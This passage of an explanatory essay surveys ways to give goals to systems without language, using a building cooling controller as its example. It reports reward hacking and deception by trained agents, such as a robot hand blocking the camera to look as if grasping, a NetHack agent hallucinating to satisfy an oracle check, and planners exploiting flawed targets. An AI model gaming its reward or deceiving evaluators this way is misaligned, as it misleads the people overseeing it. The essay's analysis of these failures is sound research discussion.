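To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues treat each input as something that may or may not have influenced the person. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which for BCOOLER's 50 measurements comes to about 10¹⁵. They don't train that many networks. They train one network while hiding inputs at random and telling it which ones are hidden, so that it can act on any combination. Then they narrow down the combinations in one of two ways:

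- ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most
- let the candidates act, and favour the ones that earn more reward

They report that the questions resolve the confusion with far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method of repeatedly consulting an expert. Trial runs need no expert, but they need a reward, which the demonstrations were supposed to replace. A crude score for the whole day might be enough here, since a controller that never starts a chiller would soon do badly on almost any measure. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses gaze data to steer the network away from misleading parts of the image, but plants don't normally record where their operators look.

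Sometimes the true cause isn't among the inputs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the braking example as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. In a plant, the hidden cause might be a phone call from a tenant. The telemetry would show an operator lowering a setpoint for no apparent reason, and hiding other inputs from the network wouldn't reveal the call.

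### Inferring what people wanted

A perfect copy of the operators would also waste as much electricity as they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by looking for a reward function that explains people's behaviour, which engineers can then use to train an agent that may do better. Early versions looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that people usually choose well but sometimes slip:

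P(behaviour | reward) ∝ exp(value of the behaviour under that reward)

(Inverse reward design makes much the same assumption about the person who writes a reward.)

Behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero in every situation, for example, is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers have known about this ambiguity since Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, one of the first on inferring rewards from behaviour. Much of it is manageable if the person always chooses perfectly. Requiring the person's choices to earn much more reward than the alternatives rules out the zero reward, and watching the person in enough different environments removes most of the remaining ambiguity.

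Real people make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this creates a worse ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The behaviour is then

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to guess both the planner p and the reward R that produced it. For any reward, some planner would produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative will, when given −R, behave exactly as p does when given R. A rational person who wants R therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants −R and always chooses what serves it worst.

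An operator might start a second chiller on hot afternoons for several reasons. A controller that inferred a reward from her behaviour and maximized it would act very differently depending on which reason it assumed.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable tenants | Sensibly | Keep the tenants comfortable |
| Uncomfortable tenants | Always gets it backwards | Make the tenants as uncomfortable as possible |
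| Nothing | Starts the chiller whatever she wants | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | Takes whatever pays most at once | Copy her |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not select the first one, although it seems the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The last two rows are simpler still, because a program can build them directly from the behaviour, whereas the first row requires an account of what the operator values and every way she falls short of it. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

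Stuart Russell questioned whether this matters in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had himself tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failed, because she missed the trick he had left for her. An observer can't tell from the moves alone whether a player is trying to win, and also needs to know about prize money, reputations and how parents play with their children.

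Armstrong later suggested that language models can supply this knowledge, because human writing is full of assumptions about what people want. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move in a chess game, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was yes when the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, but when Kasparov was playing his daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her. A commenter got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but mostly creative and unhelpful answers from the original model.

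A system trained on telemetry has no such assumptions to draw on, so its engineers have to provide them. They can easily rule out the possibility that operators want the opposite of what their actions suggest by assuming that operators are broadly trying to do their job. That assumption is reasonable and has no drawbacks, so this possibility is a poor reason to reject the method for a cooling plant.

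Consistent mistakes in the demonstrations are a more practical problem. Suppose tenants complain when they are hot but put on a jumper when they are cold, so the operators have learned to overcool the building. An algorithm that treats mistakes as random will infer from years of consistent records that the building ought to be cold. It may then find a cheaper way to keep it too cold. More records of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong inference.

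### Choosing between two clips

People can often recognize good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Most people can recognize a backflip, for example, but few can do one, and nobody can show a one-legged robot how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to train simulated robots and game-playing agents with an early form of RLHF. While the agent learns, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the method keeps refitting a reward model to all the answers so far.

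The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip, and the totals determine how likely the person should be to prefer each one:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(total₁) / (exp(total₁) + exp(total₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the method predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions match the answers as closely as possible. The method also assumes that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because they still make careless errors when one clip is obviously better.

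On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results with 5,500 comparisons on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips people compared were confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for succeeding.

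Learning the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip.

In the benchmark tasks, the agent had no language interface, but Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors who judged it a one- or two-sentence description of each task before they started comparing. The contractors in effect translated that description into a few thousand choices, filling in whatever it left out. Of these methods, this comes closest to giving a sentence to a system that can't read. It needs people to do the translating, although a vision-language model might do some of it.

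But people can only judge what they can see. The standard reward for the simulated robots penalizes using too much force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because force isn't directly visible in a video and so wouldn't affect anyone's preferences. That was sensible for an experiment, but the owner of a real robot would care about its joints. An operator comparing two charts of room temperature would overlook wear on the chillers unless the charts showed it.

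An agent trained on human comparisons can also learn to appear to do a task without doing it. In a well-known OpenAI example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. The people comparing clips couldn't judge depth, so they rewarded this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

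Collecting more comparisons wouldn't have helped by itself, because the same people would have kept preferring the same clips. *When Your AIs Deceive You* studies the general problem in theory. It uses the term "deceptive inflation" for an agent making its performance look better than it is, which fits the robot hand well. It proposes modelling what the evaluators believe about the situation, so that training can account for what they couldn't see. That would require a reasonably accurate model of their beliefs, whereas adding the white lines only required somebody to notice the trick.

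### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Even with perfectly reliable judges, a learned reward can have the same kind of hidden loophole as a written one. Suppose a reward model is exactly right in 999 out of 1,000 situations in its training data, and 100 points too high in the remaining one. Its average error is only 0.1 points, but an agent trained on it will try to spend all its time in the overrated situation, where the error is 100. The average error is low across situations people have already judged, but training pushes the agent toward different ones.

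When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for Pong sometimes learned to penalize losing a point but not to reward winning one. The resulting agent repeated the same volley indefinitely. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

Asking people to judge new kinds of behaviour as they appear works in a simulator, where an endless volley in a game harms no one. In a real building, people can judge a new behaviour only after the controller has tried it on the occupants. Training on a simulated plant avoids that problem if the simulation reproduces whatever the controller might exploit. People would also have to compare charts covering an hour or more instead of short clips. Each chart would include a dozen decisions, so a comparison would give the reward model less information about which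 of them were good.

### Planning towards a picture

A person can show the system what the result should look like instead of judging its behaviour. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) did this in *V-JEPA 2* with robot arms and a world model trained mostly on internet video.

They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video with parts of each clip hidden. The network had to predict a more abstract description of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. This description was a large set of numbers that a second copy of the network produced from the complete clip. Its predictions could therefore capture predictable things, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

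They then froze that network and trained a smaller one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The videos included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for success. The smaller network uses the current image and a proposed arm movement to predict the frozen network's description of the next image.

To reach a goal, the system goes through the following steps:

1. Turn the goal image into the same kind of description.
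2. Generate hundreds of possible movements and predict the description that would follow from each.
3. Keep the movements whose predictions are closest to the goal, generate new ones similar to them, and repeat several times.
4. Carry out the first movement of the best plan, take a new picture and start again.

In symbols, the planner chooses the actions that minimize

distance = |predicted description − description of the goal image|

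which adds up the differences between the two sets of numbers. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that learned by copying demonstrations and also takes goal images. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
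| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Planning did much better than copying on most tasks that involved an object. The exact percentages are less reliable. Placing a cup includes grasping it, yet the system succeeded more often at placing than at grasping alone. Either the set-ups differed or chance had a large effect.

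The researchers also helped the system by dividing the pick-and-place tasks into stages. They supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and fixed how many steps the robot would spend on each. Assran and colleagues say the system can't yet plan such tasks without the intermediate images, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

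*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes robot planning with a goal image as needing no task-specific training or reward. This is true of the training, but during planning the distance to the goal image acts as a reward and can be wrong in the same ways. The robot hand that seemed to be grasping an object would also have nearly matched a picture of a successful grasp taken from the same camera.

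### What a target leaves out

A picture of a cup on a shelf shows where the cup should end up, but not how it should get there. The planner's distance depends only on the predicted end state, so a route over an open laptop scores the same as a route around it. The picture can't specify what to avoid along the way, or that the job should be done gently or quietly. It also doesn't cover damage outside the frame, or damage that has disappeared by the end, such as a fright given to someone who has since left the room.

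Engineers can add some of this by hand. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the model had been trained on few larger ones. Engineers could add a speed limit or a forbidden zone to the planner in the same way, but they would have to write each one in advance, as with BCOOLER. More intermediate pictures would also narrow down the route, and a continuous series of them would amount to a demonstration.

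Pictures also include details the user doesn't care about. The distance covers the whole image, so the planner can reduce it by reproducing the position of a pen that happened to be on the table in the photograph. A person who says "put the cup on the shelf" doesn't have to mention the pen. The description of the image may give little weight to such details, but the user doesn't control which ones it keeps.

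Sensor targets also can't express "as little as possible", because a target is a specific value to reach. Suppose an engineer gives a cooling planner a target of 22 °C and zero kilowatts, and measures distance from the target by adding the differences in degrees and kilowatts. Holding the building at 22 °C takes 100 kilowatts, which is 100 units from the target. Switching the plant off lets the building reach 30 °C, which is only 8 units away, so the planner switches it off. The engineer can correct this by deciding how many kilowatts a degree is worth, but that decision is part of writing a reward formula.

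A target therefore works best when the result is visible, somebody already knows what it looks like, and how the system achieves it hardly matters. Many tasks for a robot arm at an empty table meet these conditions. Assran and colleagues say that once robots leave the laboratory, other ways of expressing goals, such as language, may be more natural.

### Prompting with a reward, a pose or a motion

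Some recent systems accept several kinds of goal without retraining. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a system trained to control a simulated human body. A user can give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to imitate. It converts each of these into a prompt, a list of numbers that selects one behaviour from a continuous range.

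The method uses what researchers call forward-backward representations. It learns two sets of numbers. The backward code B(s) describes a situation s. The forward code F(s, a, z) describes where the body will tend to go after taking action a in situation s and then following the behaviour selected by prompt z. Training adjusts both until multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a good estimate of how often the body will later visit each situation, with earlier visits counting for more:

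future visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

(The estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the training data.) None of this depends on a reward. Once the system can predict where each behaviour leads, it can calculate the value of that behaviour under any reward by multiplying visits by rewards and adding them up. The prompt for a new reward then turns out to be

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

The prompt is the average, over a sample of situations, of each situation's code multiplied by its reward. It therefore points towards the codes of well-rewarded situations and away from those of penalized ones.

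A toy version has four equally common postures, each coded as two numbers. The first is for standing or sitting and the second is for the arms.

| Posture | Code B | Reward for raised arms | Reward for raising arms only when seated, and lowering them when standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, arms down | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Standing, arms up | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Sitting, arms down | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
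| Sitting, arms up | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting prompt z | | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

The first reward gives a prompt that specifies raised arms but leaves open whether the figure stands or sits, which a pose can't do. The prompt for a goal is the code of the goal situation, so a user who shows the system a standing figure with raised arms gets (1, 1), which specifies both standing and raised arms.

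The second reward produces a prompt of zeros, the same as no reward would, because two numbers are too few to represent a rule that combines arms and posture. Real codes are much longer but still finite. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that the method can find the best behaviour for every reward only in the limit of unlimited code length and complete coverage of possible situations.

Averaging also weakens prohibitions on rare events. If a dangerous posture appears in one of every 10,000 sampled situations, a penalty of 100 points changes the prompt by only a hundredth of that posture's code. By comparison, the first reward in the table changed the prompt by 0.5 with rewards of 1. So a reward prompt, unlike a goal image, can include a prohibition, but the prohibition may barely affect the system's behavior.

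*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A single model trained in simulation controlled the robot without further training. The robot followed dances and walking styles and moved between poses. When a target pose was physically impossible, it settled into one close to it. Simple rewards for speed, wrist height or hip height made it walk, raise its arms or sit. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised.

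Reward prompts were the least reliable. Li and colleagues compared the model in simulation with an idealized version that had complete information and didn't face varying physical conditions. The practical model was about 2 percent worse at following motions, 11 percent worse at reaching poses and 26 percent worse at earning reward. Calculating the prompt from a different random sample of situations could also change the behaviour, and a few attempts went very badly for one of the two rewards they examined closely.

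The robot's behavior between instructions is more relevant to what can replace a description in words. When someone shoved it while it held a pose with its arms stretched out, it drew in its arms, took several quick steps, slowed down and returned to the pose. The prompt described only the pose. The recovery came from two other parts of training. Written penalties discouraged unsafe movements, such as pushing joints to their limits. A second network, trained to distinguish the robot's movements from recordings of human motion, rewarded the robot for moving as people do.

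Those recordings fill in what the prompt leaves out, much as text does for a language model. This is good but narrow evidence that background knowledge doesn't have to come from language. The dataset has only 40recordings, each several minutes long, and Li and colleagues say that the scope and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the motions in training. A cooling controller might learn normal practice in a similar way from years of skilled operators' logs, but nobody in this work has tried that, and the controller would also learn the operators' bad habits.

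The model also interprets rewards using only information about the robot's own body, such as its height, posture, rotation and speed. A user can therefore ask for a wrist at a certain height but can't tell the robot to keep away from a child. *OMG* (2026) gives a similar reason for placing Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero close to low-level execution, which is that they have mostly learned basic movements. Its own system works one step earlier, turning language, audio or human motion into movements for a robot to follow.

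## Whether a language model can state the goal for a system that has no language

A system that can't read could still get its goal from a sentence if a language model turned the sentence into something the system can use. For example, the operator of a cooling plant would tell the language model how to run the building. The language model would then score the controller's work, write the controller's reward formula, or help engineers find a suitable goal inside the controller's network. The controller would still take in only temperatures and flow rates. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward also needs such a go-between.

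Language models encode a lot of knowledge about what people mean by a comfortable building. But a model can apply this knowledge only to the information it gets about the plant, and somebody has to decide what that information will include.

### A language model as the judge

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 as the reward function for agents that bargain and divide money. In their example of an agent that negotiates a salary, a mother fighting for a living wage may want the agent to be stubborn, while a new employee who hopes to get on with the boss may want it to be versatile. It is hard to write a formula for "versatile" but easy to give an example of versatile behavior.

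After the agent has acted, GPT-3 receives a prompt with four parts:

- a description of the task
- the user's goal, as a description or a few examples
- a record in words of what the agent did
- a question, such as whether the agent is a versatile negotiator

A "yes" becomes a reward of 1 and a "no" a reward of 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest.

One of the tasks was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The agent played the second player on behalf of imagined users, some of whom would refuse less than 30 percent of the money and others less than 60 percent. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 judged new offers about as well as a conventional model trained on the same ten. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 was about as accurate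 as it had been with ten, while the conventional model, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by an average of 32 percent.

For each task, the researchers wrote a small program that turned the agent's behaviour into text, and GPT-3 received this text rather than the game itself. The conversion loses very little information in a negotiation over books, hats and balls, because the negotiation consists of offers that are easy to list, but it would lose much more in a building.

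The proxy here is GPT-3's answer to a question about a written record. In the researchers' example, a negotiator counts as versatile because she suggested different proposals. An agent could presumably also count as versatile by changing its offers for no reason.

### Rewards from captions

Asking a language model about every step would be slow for an agent that takes billions of them. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using the language model only before training. The agent played NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monster. On 10 to 20 percent of screens, the game shows a short message such as "The door opens."

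The method has three stages:

1. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, reads pairs of messages from recorded games and chooses the one that suggests better play, or neither.
2. A small reward model learns to predict these choices, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons.
3. An agent learns to play by collecting reward from the small model, with or without the game's own reward.

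The finished agent doesn't need Llama 2, so the same approach could in principle train a controller that runs on a cheap computer.

An agent trained only on the reward derived from Llama 2's preferences reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score gives points for going deeper into the dungeon, so an agent trained on it rushes down and meets monsters it can't handle. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences played more carefully. It fought more, lived longer and was less likely to kill its own pet. The preferences also rewarded steps that tend to lead to progress, such as opening a door, long before the game would have given any points for them.

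Changing a sentence in the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. When the prompt stated a preference for agents that maximize their gold, the agent collected 106 percent more gold than with a prompt that gave no information about the game. A preference for combat raised kills by 150 percent, but a preference for going down the dungeon raised descents by only 17 percent.

Some of the details are less reassuring. For the fighting agent, the messages with the highest rewards included "You miss the newt." as well as "You hit the newt." Both messages are evidence of combat, which is what the prompt asked for, but no player wants to miss. Klissarov and colleagues also had to stop agents from collecting the same message again and again, much as the racing boat collected the same targets. They divided the reward for a message by a power of the number of times it had already appeared in the game:

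reward = reward model's score / Nᵝ

N is the count, and β sets how quickly the reward shrinks. The reward is zero for any message that scored below a threshold. These corrections came from people who knew how reinforcement learning goes wrong, not from Llama 2.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest task was finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent that combined Llama 2's preferences with the game's reward for finding the oracle succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Nobody had previously made progress on this task without human demonstrations.

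The researchers found, however, that the agent almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters in the shape of other characters, so the agent stood beside a monster until it happened to look like the oracle. The environment then marked the task complete, because it checks only whether a nearby character looks like the oracle.

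The faulty check was part of the environment, and Llama 2's preferences were harmless by themselves. An agent trained only on the environment's reward never found the loophole. The agent that also trained on Llama 2's preferences learned to survive and fight, and these skills let it exploit the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which are each acceptable alone produce bad behaviour together. Pan and colleagues similarly found that larger networks exploited flaws that smaller ones had missed.

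Engineers would probably combine rewards in the same way for a cooling plant. Energy use is easy to measure, so they would keep it in the formula and use the language model to supply the rest. The language model could then make the controller better at exploiting a mistake in the part that people wrote.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, and with it the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. This is a good result, but an operator couldn't have predicted it from the two prompts. When a person misunderstands an instruction, the mistake usually makes sense afterwards. Here, the change in wording altered thousands of small preferences, and training turned these into a different strategy.

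The method also depends on which events the messages cover. Building control systems log some events in words, such as an alarm about high pressure in a chiller, so a language model could compare those messages. But a room that is slightly too warm all summer triggers no alarm. A controller trained on alarm messages would learn to keep every reading just inside its alarm limits.

### Formulas that a language model writes

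A language model can also write the reward as program code. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence about the task, and GPT-4 writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, gives the model a text summary of the training, and prompts it for better versions. Text2Reward, from the same year, also lets people describe what they dislike about the result so that the model can revise the code.

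Eureka automates engineers' usual trial and error and produces a formula they can read. An engineer who knows valves could spot a bonus for closing them. However, Eureka needs a measure of success to choose among its candidates, and people wrote that measure for each task. For a walking robot, it can be the distance covered. For "run the building well", writing a measure good enough to pick the best formula would solve most of the engineers' original problem.

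The model also needs information about what each variable represents. In a simulator, programmers give the variables readable names. In an old building, the records may use tags such as "T17_B", and if nobody has kept a list of what they mean, GPT-4 can only produce a guess, based on the numbers, about whether T17_B refers to a bedroom or a boiler. Any formula the model writes is still a proxy, and it can fail in all the ways a human-written reward can.

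### Scoring pictures against a sentence

For robots, a vision-language model can do the judging without captions. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, converts a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers. Its training pushed the lists for a picture and its own caption towards each other. The reward for an agent can then be how well a picture of its current state matches a sentence about the task:

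reward = (picture · sentence) / (|picture| × |sentence|)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, and the vertical bars mean the length of the arrow that each list represents. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way.

A picture of any humanoid robot matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" fairly well, because most of the sentence is true of it. An optional correction uses a second, more general sentence, "a humanoid", and measures how far the picture has moved from the general sentence towards the specific one. In an invented example where each list has only two numbers, the general sentence is (4, 0) and the specific one is (4, 3).

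| Picture | Numbers | Match with "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Progress from "a humanoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | (4, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Starting to bend | (4, 1) | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Kneeling | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 1 |

The correction spreads the scores out, which gives the agent a clearer signal. It can be applied partly or fully.

Researchers trained a simulated humanoid this way, with a single sentence for each task as the only source of reward. It learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits. It could not learn to stand on one leg, cross its arms or put its hands on its hips competently, which the researchers attributed to the limits of CLIP. When they tried CLIP models of different sizes on the kneeling task, only the largest publicly available one had any success.

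The researchers expected reward hacking and saw little. Smaller CLIP models produced some behaviour that looked like it, which disappeared with larger ones. This is encouraging, but the agent only had to hold a pose in a simulator, where there isn't much to exploit. Using a larger CLIP model also made the judge stronger while leaving the agent's abilities much the same. Byrnes's objection to learned judges concerns the opposite situation, in which the agent improves and searches harder for pictures the judge overrates.

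The score also depends on things unrelated to the task. In a simulated test where a toy car has to climb a hill, the reward was highest in the right place but rose unevenly on the way there. It rose more smoothly when the researchers gave the scene more realistic textures. The textures didn't change how close the car was to the goal, but they made the scene look more like the real-world pictures CLIP had learned from.

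The proxy here is how closely the view from one camera matches a caption. The robot hand that blocked the view of an object fooled people who couldn't judge depth, and a vision-language model using the same camera gets no better view. A camera shows little about how a cooling plant is performing, because a well-run chiller and a badly run one look the same in a photograph. Engineers could plot the readings as a chart, but chart captions usually describe what the lines show and seldom mention whether the tenants were satisfied.

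### Instructions that a robot ignores

Engineers could instead give the learner its own language interface by training it on recordings paired with instructions. Many recent robot models work this way, taking in a camera image and a sentence and outputting movements. But accepting a sentence as input doesn't guarantee that the sentence affects the movements.

LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 set of tests built on simulated household tasks, varied the scene and the wording of the instruction for several such models. Changes in wording had little effect on the models. Further tests showed that they tended to ignore the instruction altogether, which would explain why rewording it made so little difference.

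This is the same problem as in the maze with the cheese in the corner. If every training scene with a bowl and a plate comes with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate, the picture alone is enough to predict the right movement, so training does not push the network to use the instruction. The network will appear to follow instructions until someone asks for something else in a familiar scene.

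A plant's records would be even worse in this respect. The operators had a single instruction throughout, to run the building well. If engineers attached that sentence to years of telemetry, the network could learn nothing from it because it would be the same in every example. They would need records of the plant under different instructions in similar weather, such as a week of putting comfort first and a week of saving as much electricity as possible. They would also need to check that the network sets the valves differently when the instruction changes.

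### Putting telemetry into words

Most of these methods need a description of what the system did. Text games come with one, and images come close because people have written captions for so many of them, but valve positions have no such captions.

SensorLM, which Google researchers presented in 2025, learns from recordings by wearable devices paired with captions that a program writes. The program uses averages and other statistics, trends and spikes in the readings, and recorded events such as exercise or sleep. A network trained on these pairs can learn to connect a word like "running" with a pattern of movement and heartbeats, but the captions can't give it information that isn't in the readings or the wearer's records.

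The same could be done for a building, and the choice of what to include would decide how useful the language model is. BCOOLER's 50 measurements every five minutes come to 14,400 readings a day, so a caption must leave nearly all of them out. Suppose a controller has learned policy C's trick of cooling the thermometer and not the room. A program might summarize the afternoon like this:

> Room temperature steady at 22 °C. Energy use 40 percent below last week.

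A language model asked whether the building is running well would say yes. Now suppose the program adds another line:

> The damper beside the thermometer is fully open. All other dampers are closed.

A good language model would probably flag the trick as suspicious, even if no engineer had thought of it in advance, because its training data covers air flow and badly placed thermostats. This is an advantage over a formula, in which damper positions have no effect unless somebody has given them a weight.

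But someone still had to put the dampers in the caption. The caption program has replaced the formula as the proxy, and leaving information out of a caption does the same harm as leaving a condition out of a reward. Writing captions is easier than writing a formula, though, because the engineer only has to say which readings might matter to a knowledgeable reader, not how much each one matters. Including too many readings uses more computing time and attention, but it doesn't push the controller towards a wrong goal.

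Some of what the operator wants won't be in any caption. If no sensor measures noise, the language model has no way to detect that the valves are keeping guests awake, even if it can state that guests dislike noise.

### Picking a goal from what a system already knows

Byrnes has suggested a different use for learned concepts. Instead of rewarding an AI until it acquires the right goal, engineers could wait until it has learned a suitable concept, find that concept in its network, and make it the goal directly. He proposed this in 2023 for brain-like AGI and called it a plan for "mediocre alignment". It goes roughly like this:

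1. Train the AI until it understands the concept, but stop before it can resist changes.
2. Play it videos in which people say the words "human flourishing", and record which parts of its network become active.
3. Check that these parts stand for the thing itself, and not for the sound of somebody saying the words.
4. Edit the value function so that any thought which activates them scores very highly.

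Byrnes compares the result to a person who hears someone they admire rave about the moon. The person may start to collect moon-themed cards, volunteer as an astronaut and strongly oppose anyone who wants to blow it up. It makes little sense to call the moon good or bad, but people attach feelings to concepts all the time, and Byrnes thinks an AI's value function could likewise assign value to them.

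In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, counts this among two plans that deserve far more attention. (The "taxes" are the extra burdens of making an AI safe.) Herd argues that selecting a concept the AI has already learned is easier than building one through rewards. A reward is a single number, and an AI has to work out from many such numbers what its trainers had in mind. Learning by prediction uses far more information, because every part of what happens next can correct the network, so it can produce much richer concepts. Herd compares this to teaching an alien the meaning of kindness. Showing it examples might leave it with the idea of charity, but if you could read its mind, you could say "that!" whenever it thought of the right thing.

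Byrnes himself has become less hopeful about the plan. He always admitted that he couldn't predict what an AI with such a goal would do. It might neglect to recharge its batteries if engineers set the value of everything else to zero, or come to value useful habits for their own sake if they don't. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that the plan has "severe issues" which may have no solution. His main worry is that the AI keeps learning after the edit. A concept that is coherent when engineers select it can split into separate parts as the AI discovers new facts and options, and nobody controls which parts the AI will then value. He also dislikes how alien such a motivation would be, since no agent has ever had one like it.

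The proxy in this plan is a pattern of activity in a network. Unlike a written reward, it doesn't require anyone to define "flourishing", but step 2 works only if the AI has been trained on human language. A cooling controller has not, so the word "comfortable" will not activate any pattern in its network.

Engineers could instead look for the concept with examples, by picking out weeks when the tenants were comfortable and checking which parts of the network were active only in those weeks. If most of those weeks were in spring, they might find the part that represents mild weather, which a controller can't do much about. But if they found the part that represents an empty building, a capable enough planner might achieve its goal by driving the tenants out. This would be goal misgeneralisation again, except that the engineers would have chosen the wrong feature, rather than the network learning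 it in training.

### Whether the concept is there to find

All of this assumes that the system has the concept. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on this assumption. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into the terms in which a powerful AI thinks. If that's true, people can still instruct an AI or select its goals. If it's badly wrong, the AI may contain nothing that corresponds to a human, let alone to human values, and Wentworth would find a 99 percent chance of catastrophe reasonable. Yudkowsky expects AI concepts to be fundamentally alien, and Wentworth puts the chance that he's right at about 10 to 20 percent.

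One commenter on the post predicts that human and AI concepts will match well for things that help to predict the natural world, such as electrons, and less well for what one can do with things. The match should be worst for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand", for example, describes a relation between an explanation and a mind, and an AI that experiences nothing like effort may not have the concept. The commenter puts human values in this last group.

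Another commenter disagreed about values, arguing that human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people. Representing what people are trying to achieve would therefore be an efficient way for an AI to predict their behaviour, and the AI would not need to share their values to represent them.

Both arguments apply to a cooling plant. A network that predicts the plant's telemetry will very likely develop some representation of a chiller that is about to fail, because a failure affects many later readings. It will represent tenants' comfort only if comfort also affects the readings. In a building where tenants can adjust their thermostats, their discomfort shows up in the data as changes to the settings, which a good predictor has to anticipate. But if the controls are sealed, tenants may be uncomfortable for years without affecting the readings. The network then probably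 won't have a concept of comfort for any search method to find.

### Translating a network's activity into English

Engineers could select a concept more easily if they could read the network's internal activity. Recent work has made this at least partly possible for language models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together. One takes an activation, a list of numbers from inside a language model as it reads some text, and writes a description in English. The other takes only that description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training minimizes

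error = average of |h − h′|²

where h is the original activation and h′ the recovered one. A description that leaves out something important makes recovery harder, so training pushes the first network to mention it. The finished translators in the study recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions helped researchers find a fault in training data. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

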